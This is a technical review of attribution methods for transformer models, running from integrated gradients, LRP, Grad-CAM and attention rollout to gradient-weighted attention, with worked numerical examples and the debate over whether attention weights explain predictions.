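# Gradient-weighted attention as an attribution method for transformers, from classification to text generation

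## Attention maps, gradients and attribution scores

An attribution method scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it contributed to a particular output. If a classifier labels a film review negative, the method scores every word of the review. If a system translates an English sentence into German, the method can score every English word once for each German word. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, use attention weights to move information between the words of their input. Gradient-weighted attention is an attribution method for transformers that multiplies each attention weight by a gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to that weight.

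Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution formally. A network computes a function F of an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ). An attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to a baseline input x′ that represents the absence of information. The definition includes a baseline because crediting a cause requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. Two of their examples show how such scores are useful. In a translation of "good morning ladies and gentlemen", most of the attribution for the output piece "und" went to "and", as it should. In a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question, an accidental association that a developer would want to find.

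### What a transformer computes

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a learned vector, the embedding, and adds information about the token's place in the sequence. Each layer then updates the vector at every position.

Attention is the step in which positions exchange information. In the design of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of query i with key j measures how well the two match. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the whole computation is

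$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The softmax exponentiates the numbers in each row and divides them by their total, so that every row of A is positive and sums to one. The factor √d keeps the dot products from growing with d; Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products push the softmax into regions where its gradient nearly vanishes.

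The matrix A is the attention map, and its entry (i, j) is the weight position i gives to position j. Suppose the scaled scores of position 3 against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output at position 3 is 0.67v₁ + 0.24v₂ + 0.09v₃. This output also depends on the value vectors, which the map doesn't show. If v₁ is close to zero, token 1 contributes almost nothing to position 3 despite its large weight. If v₁ points towards the wrong class, adding it lowers the score of the right one.

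A layer also has several attention maps, one per head. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel, each with its own projections and with queries and keys of length 64, then joined the outputs and projected them back to the model's width of 512. Their encoder has six layers, so it produces 48 attention weights for each pair of positions.

Around each attention step runs a residual connection: the network adds the step's output to its input, so a token's vector travels upward even if no head attends to it. A feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, with a residual connection of its own. After the first layer, the vector at position j is already a mixture of several tokens, and a weight on position j in layer five is not a weight on token j. (Attention rollout, a technique from 2020, tries to trace this mixing by multiplying the maps of all layers.)

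Many classifiers put an extra token, [CLS], in front of the input and compute the class scores from its final vector. A text generator predicts the next token from the vector at the last position so far, and it needs a causal mask to stop each position from attending to later ones. The mask sets every score with j > i to −∞ before the softmax, so the exponential makes their weights exactly zero. The first row of a three-token map is then (1, 0, 0).

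The raw scores for classes or vocabulary items are called logits, and a final softmax turns them into probabilities. An attribution method differentiates one number, the target score, which can be either a logit or a probability. A class's logit is its own score, but its probability depends on how that logit compares with the others, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If the target is a probability, the gradients are therefore very small when the model is very confident.

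### Gradients as estimates of removal

The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which F changes when xᵢ moves slightly and everything else stays put. In a linear model it says all there is to say. For F = 3x₁ − 2x₂ at the input (2, 1), the gradients are 3 and −2, the products of gradient and input are 6 and −2, and setting x₁ to zero lowers F by exactly 6. In a deep network the gradient varies from point to point, and the product is only a first-order estimate:

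$$F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) \;\approx\; x_i \,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

To estimate the effect of removing a token, one multiplies each component of its embedding by the matching component of the gradient and adds up the products. A single backward pass gives these estimates for all tokens, whereas actually removing the tokens requires a separate run for each one.

The same estimate can be applied to attention weights as well as inputs. With y as the target score, the product Aᵢⱼ · ∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ estimates how much y would fall if the attention weight from position i to position j in one head were set to zero and the other weights in the row stayed the same. This is the simplest way to understand gradient-weighted attention, and it implies that the method has the same weaknesses as the estimate.

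The chief weakness is that a gradient describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, whereas removing a feature is a large change. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) note in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of heatmap methods for images, that local sensitivity need not be causal contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then saturates and stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though removing the input by moving x from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

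Their repair, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in the function's output. In general, the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral to within 5%, though Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 points for translation, where the network was highly nonlinear. Each point requires a gradient computation.

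The method still needs a baseline, which is awkward to choose for text. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding, which corresponds to no text. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

Completeness also does not determine how inputs should share credit when they act together. For F = min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁. The Shapley-Shubik method from economics, which averages over the orders in which one could switch the inputs on, gives each variable one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method to the other is somewhat subjective. They also claimed that their axioms uniquely determine integrated gradients, but later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic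 Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) made a new case for uniqueness within a stated class of methods, using different sets of axioms.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A heatmap can therefore convince a reader while misrepresenting the model. The paper's worrying example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with the model's reasoning. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, which may be true of the absurd-looking high score for "charles".

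Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since anyone able to recognise the right explanation would not need one. They extend this to tests of whether explanations help people do a task. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at the task, even though the highlights carry no information about which tokens the model used.

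They also expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, for a given model, task or region of inputs. Heatmaps are at a particular disadvantage because giving each token one score assumes that the tokens contribute independently, which they don't in a phrase like "not good".

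### Testing scores by removing tokens

The usual test of faithfulness removes parts of the input in order of their attribution scores and measures the effect on accuracy. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) uses two versions on images. The positive perturbation test masks pixels from the highest score to the lowest, so accuracy should drop early. The negative test reverses the order, and accuracy should stay high for longer. Both are scored by the area under the accuracy curve as 10% to 90% of the pixels are masked. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) applies the same tests to tokens.

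For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark with human-marked evidence, use a closely related pair of measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original prediction, and r the set of top-scoring tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the tokens with the highest attribution scores, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept, so lower is better, despite the name. Because both results depend on how many tokens count as "top", DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

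For the three-token review "truly awful film", the table compares a sensible ranking with its reverse. The invented probabilities for the label "negative" are 0.90 for the full text, 0.88 for "truly awful", 0.80 for "awful", 0.40 for "truly film" and 0.35 for "film". The perturbation results are averages over removing one and two tokens, and the other two measures use only the top token.

| Ranking, highest first | Positive test (low is good) | Negative test (high is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
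|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful, truly, film | 0.375 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| film, truly, awful | 0.84 | 0.375 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

All the measures agree with three tokens and two opposite rankings, but they often disagree on real data. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, a paper from May 2026, compares its own method with the 2021 method on an image in which a zebra is the competing class. The older method gives the zebra and the background small positive scores. As long as those scores stay below the target animal's, the positive test doesn't distinguish the methods, because the zebra and background pixels are removed last. The negative test does, because the newer method gives the zebra negative scores, so the strongest evidence for the competing class is removed first.

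The ERASER results show a similar split between attention and gradients. Simple gradients beat attention weights on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets (0.180 against 0.105 on e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, with 0.081 for random scores), while attention matched the human-marked evidence better in six. DeYoung and colleagues take this as a sign that attention is plausible without being faithful. But in their own figures, attention did better on sufficiency in five of the seven datasets. The attention they tested also sits in a pooling layer on top of the text encoder, so the result does not carry over directly to the heads inside a transformer. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, cite a starker conflict: the explanations that needed the fewest deletions to flip a decision could have the worst sufficiency.

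Integrated gradients does poorly on these measures despite its theoretical basis. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared eight methods on BERT text classifiers, allowing each about 1,000 passes through the network. On ordinarily trained models, integrated gradients came last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness in four of the five datasets in the main comparison. A search that used first-order estimates to decide which tokens to swap lost to random search in all ten comparisons, once by less than a point. Random search has an advantage because it tries many token sets and keeps the one with the best test score. This doesn't fully explain the poor results of integrated gradients, because LIME, which fits a linear model to the effects of random deletions and does not optimise the test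 score directly, also beat it throughout.

The tests may also be unreliable. A text with half its tokens missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's confidence may then drop because the input is strange, regardless of what the missing tokens meant. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this as a reason for preferring axioms to experiments. Hase and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words and a word is "removed" by replacing it with a mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's prediction for the mask token alone, which never occurred in training. That prediction comes from the random initial weights and the training settings, which people do not expect a heatmap to reflect.

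The method used to remove tokens affects how much accuracy a model loses. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and used the loss of accuracy to gauge how unlike the training data the inputs were. Blocking attention to the tokens and substituting a mask token did the least damage. Zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than mask tokens on one dataset, and averaging over likely replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. They then trained models on full texts together with texts from which random tokens had been removed. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average on normal inputs but rose by up to 22.9 points on inputs with tokens removed, and the gaps between removal methods almost closed. However, the explanations scored worse. For random search, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Explanations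 of an ordinary model therefore score well partly because it is easy to find deletions that disrupt its predictions. Retraining gives a cleaner test, but the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining.

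## Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and attention rollout, 2015 to 2020

Gradient-weighted attention methods build on three older techniques. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM come from image classification, where they show which parts of a picture led to a label. Attention rollout came from language processing in 2020, a year after researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

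### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP splits a classifier's output into one number per input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it for classifiers whose output f(x) is positive when an image contains a given object and negative when it doesn't. A pixel with positive relevance is evidence for the object, and a pixel with negative relevance is evidence against it. The computation starts at the output and works backward. At each layer it divides the relevance of every neuron among the neurons that feed it, so that the total never changes:

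$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{k} R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i} R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_{d} R_d^{(1)}$$

This property, called conservation, isn't enough to make the scores meaningful, as Bach and colleagues point out. For example, a linear classifier's two inputs might contribute 6 and −2 to an output of 4. Dividing the 4 in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives the inputs scores of 3 and 1. These scores conserve the total, but they make the second input look like support for a decision it counted against.

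The basic rule of LRP keeps the signs. A neuron i with activation aᵢ contributes aᵢwᵢₖ to the neuron k above it, where wᵢₖ is the weight of the connection, and it receives the same fraction of k's relevance:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

In the linear example the fractions are 6/4 and −2/4, so the relevances are 6 and −2. A hidden layer adds one more step. Let x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and let the network compute h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) = 4, h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3 and y = h₁ − h₂ = 1. The output's relevance of 1 splits into 4 for h₁ and −3 for h₂. Each hidden neuron then divides its relevance between the two inputs:

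| | Share from h₁ | Share from h₂ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| x₂ | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Sum | 4 | −3 | 1 |

Gradient times input gives the same scores, since the gradients of y are 2 and −3. The two methods agree in any ReLU network without bias terms. If the relevance of neuron k is its activation times its gradient, the activation cancels the denominator in the rule, because the two are equal for an active neuron. The relevance of neuron i is then aᵢ times the gradient at i. In such a network the basic rule therefore adds nothing to what the gradient already provides, and LRP is of practical interest mainly for its modified rules.

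One reason to modify the rule is that the denominator can come close to zero. If two inputs contribute 6 and −5.9, their sum is 0.1, and a single unit of relevance turns into 60 and −59. The ε-rule enlarges the denominator by a constant ε. With ε = 1, the shares shrink to about 5.45 and −5.36. They now sum to about 0.09 instead of 1, so the rule is more stable but no longer conserves relevance. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the ε-rule in the last layer of a classifier for tissue images.

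Another variant counts only positive contributions. In the example, x₁ would receive all of h₁'s relevance and x₂ none. The shares remain bounded and their total is unchanged, but the scores no longer show that x₂ lowered h₁. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* adds that this variant assumes ReLU activations, whereas transformers typically use functions such as GELU, which can output negative values.

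The theoretical argument for these rules comes from the Taylor expansion. Bach and colleagues consider a root point x₀, an input near x at which the classifier is undecided and f(x₀) = 0. To first order,

$$f(x) \approx \sum_d (x_d - x_{0,d})\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}(x_0)$$

so each term is a candidate score for one pixel. The root point does the work of a baseline. Deep Taylor decomposition, a later framework, applies the idea to one layer at a time instead of the whole network. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* gives the resulting rule, which in the notation used here is

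$$R_i = \sum_k a_i\, \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial a_i}\, \frac{R_k}{L_k}$$

where Lₖ is the k-th output of the layer. For a linear layer the derivative is wᵢₖ, and the formula reduces to the basic rule. It conserves relevance only if the products of activation and derivative add up to Lₖ. A linear layer without a bias meets this condition, but L = a² doesn't, because a · 2a is twice L. Attention multiplies weights and values that both depend on the input, so it has a similar problem, and LRP rules made for attention layers came later.

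Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, and they say that several rules with different results may satisfy these constraints. Two LRP heatmaps of the same prediction can therefore differ because their makers chose different rules.

LRP can be run once for each class to obtain scores for or against that class. *What is relevant in a text document?* did this with text classifiers. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* reports that in practice the heatmaps for different classes often look alike. Some variants subtract the maps of the competing classes to bring out the difference.

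The same paper describes the first use of LRP on transformers, by Voita and colleagues in 2019. They thought averaging a layer's attention heads gave a poor summary, because some heads matter more than others. They used LRP to rank the heads and decide which to remove. But they stopped the backward pass at the heads instead of carrying relevance down to the input, so the scores measured how much a head mattered but not which words it mattered for.

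### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network, the standard image classifier before transformers, produces a stack of feature maps at each layer. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, makes a heatmap for class c by adding up the feature maps of one layer, each with its own weight:

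$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial M^k_{uv}}, \qquad \text{heatmap}^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c M^k\Big)$$

Here Mᵏ is the k-th feature map, Z is its number of cells, and yᶜ is the class score. The weight αₖᶜ is the gradient averaged over the whole map, and the ReLU removes regions that count against the class.

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), a 2016 method. Eshghi and colleagues explain in their review that CAM took its weights from the classifier, which worked only if the network averaged each feature map and passed the averages to a linear layer. In such a network, the gradient at every cell is the classifier weight divided by Z, the number of cells in the map, so Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap as CAM up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM needs only a gradient, so it also works on networks without that design and for targets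 such as the score of an image caption.

Suppose one feature map responds with a 4 at the top left of an image, where there is a cat, and another responds with a 2 at the bottom right, where there is a dog. For the class "cat", the averaged gradients are 0.5 and −0.5. The weighted sum is 2 at the cat and −1 at the dog, so the ReLU leaves only the cat. For "dog", the averages are −0.25 and 1, so only the dog remains. The feature maps are the same for both classes, so the heatmaps differ only because of the gradients.

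Every gradient method starts from the score of one class, yet many produce nearly the same heatmap for every class. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* attributes this to propagating the signal all the way to the pixels, where the most conspicuous parts of the image obscure the differences between classes. Grad-CAM avoids the problem by stopping at a deep layer, but this makes its heatmaps coarse. If a network has reduced an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarging the grid cannot restore the lost detail.

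Averaging the gradients also loses information. If the gradient is 1 in the left half of a feature map and −1 in the right half, the average is zero and the map disappears from the sum, although both halves affected the score. LayerCAM, a later variant that Eshghi and colleagues review, weights each location by its own positive gradient, so it can use finer detail from shallower layers. Gradient-weighted attention also multiplies entry by entry, so in this respect it is closer to LayerCAM than to Grad-CAM.

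### The dispute over attention weights

By 2019 language researchers often published heatmaps of attention weights, assuming that the words with high weights were responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption on models other than transformers, mainly bidirectional LSTMs. These recurrent networks process a text word by word in both directions and produce a hidden state hₜ for each word. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight αₜ, and the classifier receives only the weighted sum Σαₜhₜ.

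Jain and Wallace first compared attention with gradients and leave-one-out scores, two other measures of importance. A leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when one word is missing. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The mean correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and leave-one-out scores mostly agreed considerably better with each other than with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspected that the LSTM caused the low correlations, because each of its hidden states can contain information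 from every word in the text.

Jain and Wallace also reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should change it. They shuffled the weights for each text 100 times, and they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the trained model attended to "waste", but the search found weights that favoured "was" and gave the same prediction. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The search found such alternatives for many texts in most datasets. The clearest exception was a set of hospital discharge summaries in which a few words reveal that a patient has diabetes. Moving attention off those words did change the prediction.

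Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. IMDb reviews average 179 words and the classifier produces a single score, so many weightings will give the same result. If three words would contribute 1, 2 and 3 to the score at full weight, then putting all the weight on the middle word gives 2, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text and bypassed the trained parameters that compute the weights, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce these alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

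They began their own experiments by setting all the attention weights equal. On two news datasets this lowered F1, a measure of accuracy, by less than 0.01, so attention contributed little there and shuffling its weights could prove little. On the diabetes data F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained a rival model to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This answers the complaint that no real model would produce the alternatives. On IMDb, one rival scored 0.906 against the original's 0.902, with clearly different weights, so alternative weightings exist for whole models, not just for single texts. But pushing the weights further apart usually changed the predictions more than the text-by-text search had suggested. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objected that, with this training target, a rival has to repeat the original's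 mistakes, so it will tend to learn the same patterns in the data and therefore similar attention weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights carry information about the words, they should help this model too. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the word weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film reviews) | IMDb |
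|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were more useful than those the simple model learned, and on three of the four datasets the rival's weights were much worse. Trained attention is therefore not arbitrary. But weights that help a second model classify texts may not describe how the first model did so, and the result is better evidence of which words are informative than of faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that people looking for one true, faithful explanation should be cautious.

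Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer, not the original words. In models that classify reviews and questions, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and reran the final classification layer. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that the weights rank inputs correctly. But in models that weight sentences, for 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision.

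They next removed items one at a time until the decision changed, following four different rankings: random order, attention weight, the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and the product of weight and gradient. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Ranking by attention beat random order but often did much worse than either ranking that used gradients. In all 16 models with an encoder below the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. The product often did slightly better than the gradient alone. It is an early form of gradient-weighted attention, but it was limited to one attention layer, was used only to compare rankings, and did not carry the scores back to the words.

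Most of the improvement over attention came from the gradient, and the way the test removes items may be part of the reason. The product of weight and gradient assumes that the other weights stay the same, whereas Serrano and Smith rescaled them. With gᵢ for the gradient with respect to the weight αᵢ, the first-order estimate of the drop in probability then becomes

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\Big(g_i - \sum_j \alpha_j g_j\Big)$$

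The effect of removing an item depends on how far its gradient lies above the weighted average. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and every item has a gradient of 2. The products of weight and gradient are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, but removing any one item makes no difference to first order, because the weighted average is also 2.

Decisions changed much later in models with recurrent encoders than in models whose encoders combine only neighbouring words, and earliest in models without an encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, although the product of the two was still often more efficient. The recurrent encoder had apparently spread the evidence from a few words over many hidden states. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) similarly found that attention weights correlated more strongly with the importance of hidden states than with the importance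 of the words themselves. A transformer mixes its tokens again at every layer, so the problem should be at least as serious there, although Serrano and Smith did not test self-attention or multiple heads.

Researchers who study attention heads have since come to rely less on visualising the weights and more on changing heads and observing the effect, a shift described in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026). The weights are hard to read partly because one head can do several unrelated jobs, which an average over texts would blend. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that Anthropic built for examining heads across many texts, describes a head in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 that links newlines, the two halves of a year such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words.

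Another example from Luger and colleagues shows why the attended token can mislead. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head in a middle layer attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had transferred information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the vector at "a", and the later head responded to that information. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A heatmap of the later head would highlight "a", although the word's own meaning was irrelevant. Crediting the charity's name requires tracing the information back through the earlier layers.

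### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input. Both treat the transformer as a graph in which the nodes are the positions at each layer and the edges are the attention weights between them. Their experiments averaged the heads of each layer to obtain a single map A. With the residual connection included, a layer that does nothing but attend would multiply the token vectors by A + I, where I is the identity matrix. Halving this makes each row sum to one again:

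$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

This method is called attention rollout. Later papers sometimes leave out the factor of one half. Omitting it multiplies all the scores by the same number, so their ranking doesn't change.

For a worked example, take two layers and three tokens, with [CLS] as token 1. In the first layer, let the rows of the attention map be (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Averaging the map with the identity gives

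$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, let [CLS] attend with weights (0.2, 0.8, 0), which become (0.6, 0.4, 0). The scores for a classifier come from the [CLS] row of the product, the readout row, so the other rows of the second layer don't matter:

$$0.6\,(0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0.2) + 0.4\,(0,\ 0.7,\ 0.3) + 0\,(0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.8) = (0.36,\ 0.40,\ 0.24)$$

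Token 3 receives 0.24 even though [CLS] does not attend to position 3 in the second layer, because its information reaches [CLS] by two paths. In the first, [CLS] attends to token 3 in the first layer and to itself in the second, which contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. In the other, position 2 attends to token 3 in the first layer and [CLS] attends to position 2 in the second, which contributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out the same sum over paths and shows that matrix multiplication computes it for all tokens at once.

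Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each weight as the capacity of an edge. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and [CLS]. Each path carries as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the example, token 3 can send 0.2 through [CLS] and 0.3 through position 2, for a score of 0.5. Tokens 1 and 2 each score 0.6. The scores add up to 1.7 because the method computes each maximum separately, and they are closer together than the rollout scores. In deeper networks, paths can share edges, so adding their separate flows could exceed an edge's capacity, and computing the score requires a maximum-flow algorithm. According to Abnar and Zuidema, the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout, so doubling the length of a text would require 16 times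 as much computation for flow.

They tested both methods on a small transformer with six layers and eight heads, which predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, recorded the effect on the probability of the correct answer and computed the rank correlation with the scores at each layer:

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
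|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention is close to useless in the middle layers, where rollout and flow do better. But the raw weights of the first layer scored 0.69, almost as high as the full rollout at 0.71. Abnar and Zuidema consider flow more reliable than rollout. In the last layer, flow correlates better with input gradients (0.61 against 0.54), but not with the results of word replacement. All three methods did badly on DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, after it was trained on film reviews. Their last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The evidence that rollout shows what a model used was therefore thin from the start, and rollout's best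 results came from a small model on a task where one word usually decides the answer.

Attention rollout also rests on strong assumptions. It gives the residual connection half the weight in every layer, whatever the size of the vectors, and it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Abnar and Zuidema mention that rollout also favours the beginning of the text in models with a causal mask, because every position can attend to the first token but only the last position can attend to the last one. Suppose each position in a three-token text attends equally to all the tokens available to it. After two layers, rollout gives the last position scores of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 for the three tokens. The first token scores higher than the second, even though no position that can attend to both gives the first more weight. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions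 each token can attend to before applying rollout or attention flow to such a model.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* identifies the two limits of rollout that matter most for what followed. One is that the formula contains only attention maps and no target score. In the worked example, rollout gives the same scores of 0.36, 0.40 and 0.24 whether the question is why the review is negative or why it might be positive. For an image of a cat and a dog, it gives a single heatmap for both animals.

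Rollout also cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, because attention weights are never negative. Token 2 in the worked example reaches [CLS] by two paths, with weights of 0.12 and 0.28. If the information on one path raised the class score by 1 and the information on the other lowered it by 1, the token's net effect would be zero, but rollout would still give it 0.40, the highest score of the three tokens. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's test sentences, the verb should agree with "article". Their model correctly predicted the singular, but rollout gave high scores both to "article" and to "systems", a plural noun between "article" and the verb. The heatmap doesn't show that "systems" is evidence for the wrong verb form.

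A gradient has a sign and is computed for a particular target score, so it can add the sign and target that attention rollout lacks. Abnar and Zuidema ended their rollout paper by suggesting a gradient-based method for adjusting the attention weights, and Transformer attribution did this in December 2020.

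## Gradients combined with attention in classifiers, 2020 and 2021

Multiplying an attention weight by its gradient estimates how much the information sent along that connection added to the target score. Two methods from Tel Aviv University score tokens with products of this kind. Transformer attribution (December 2020) multiplies the attention gradients by LRP relevance, while Generic Attention-model Explainability, or GAE (March 2021), multiplies them by the attention weights.

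### What attention times gradient estimates

In one attention head, O = AV, so the output at position i is a weighted sum of value vectors, oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. Call the term Aᵢⱼvⱼ the message from position j to position i. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the target score y with respect to oᵢ. This vector reflects everything the network does afterwards, including the feed-forward networks, the later layers and the classifier. Raising Aᵢⱼ by a small amount δ adds δvⱼ to oᵢ and changes y by about δ(gᵢ · vⱼ). Therefore

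$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j, \qquad A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot (A_{ij} v_j)$$

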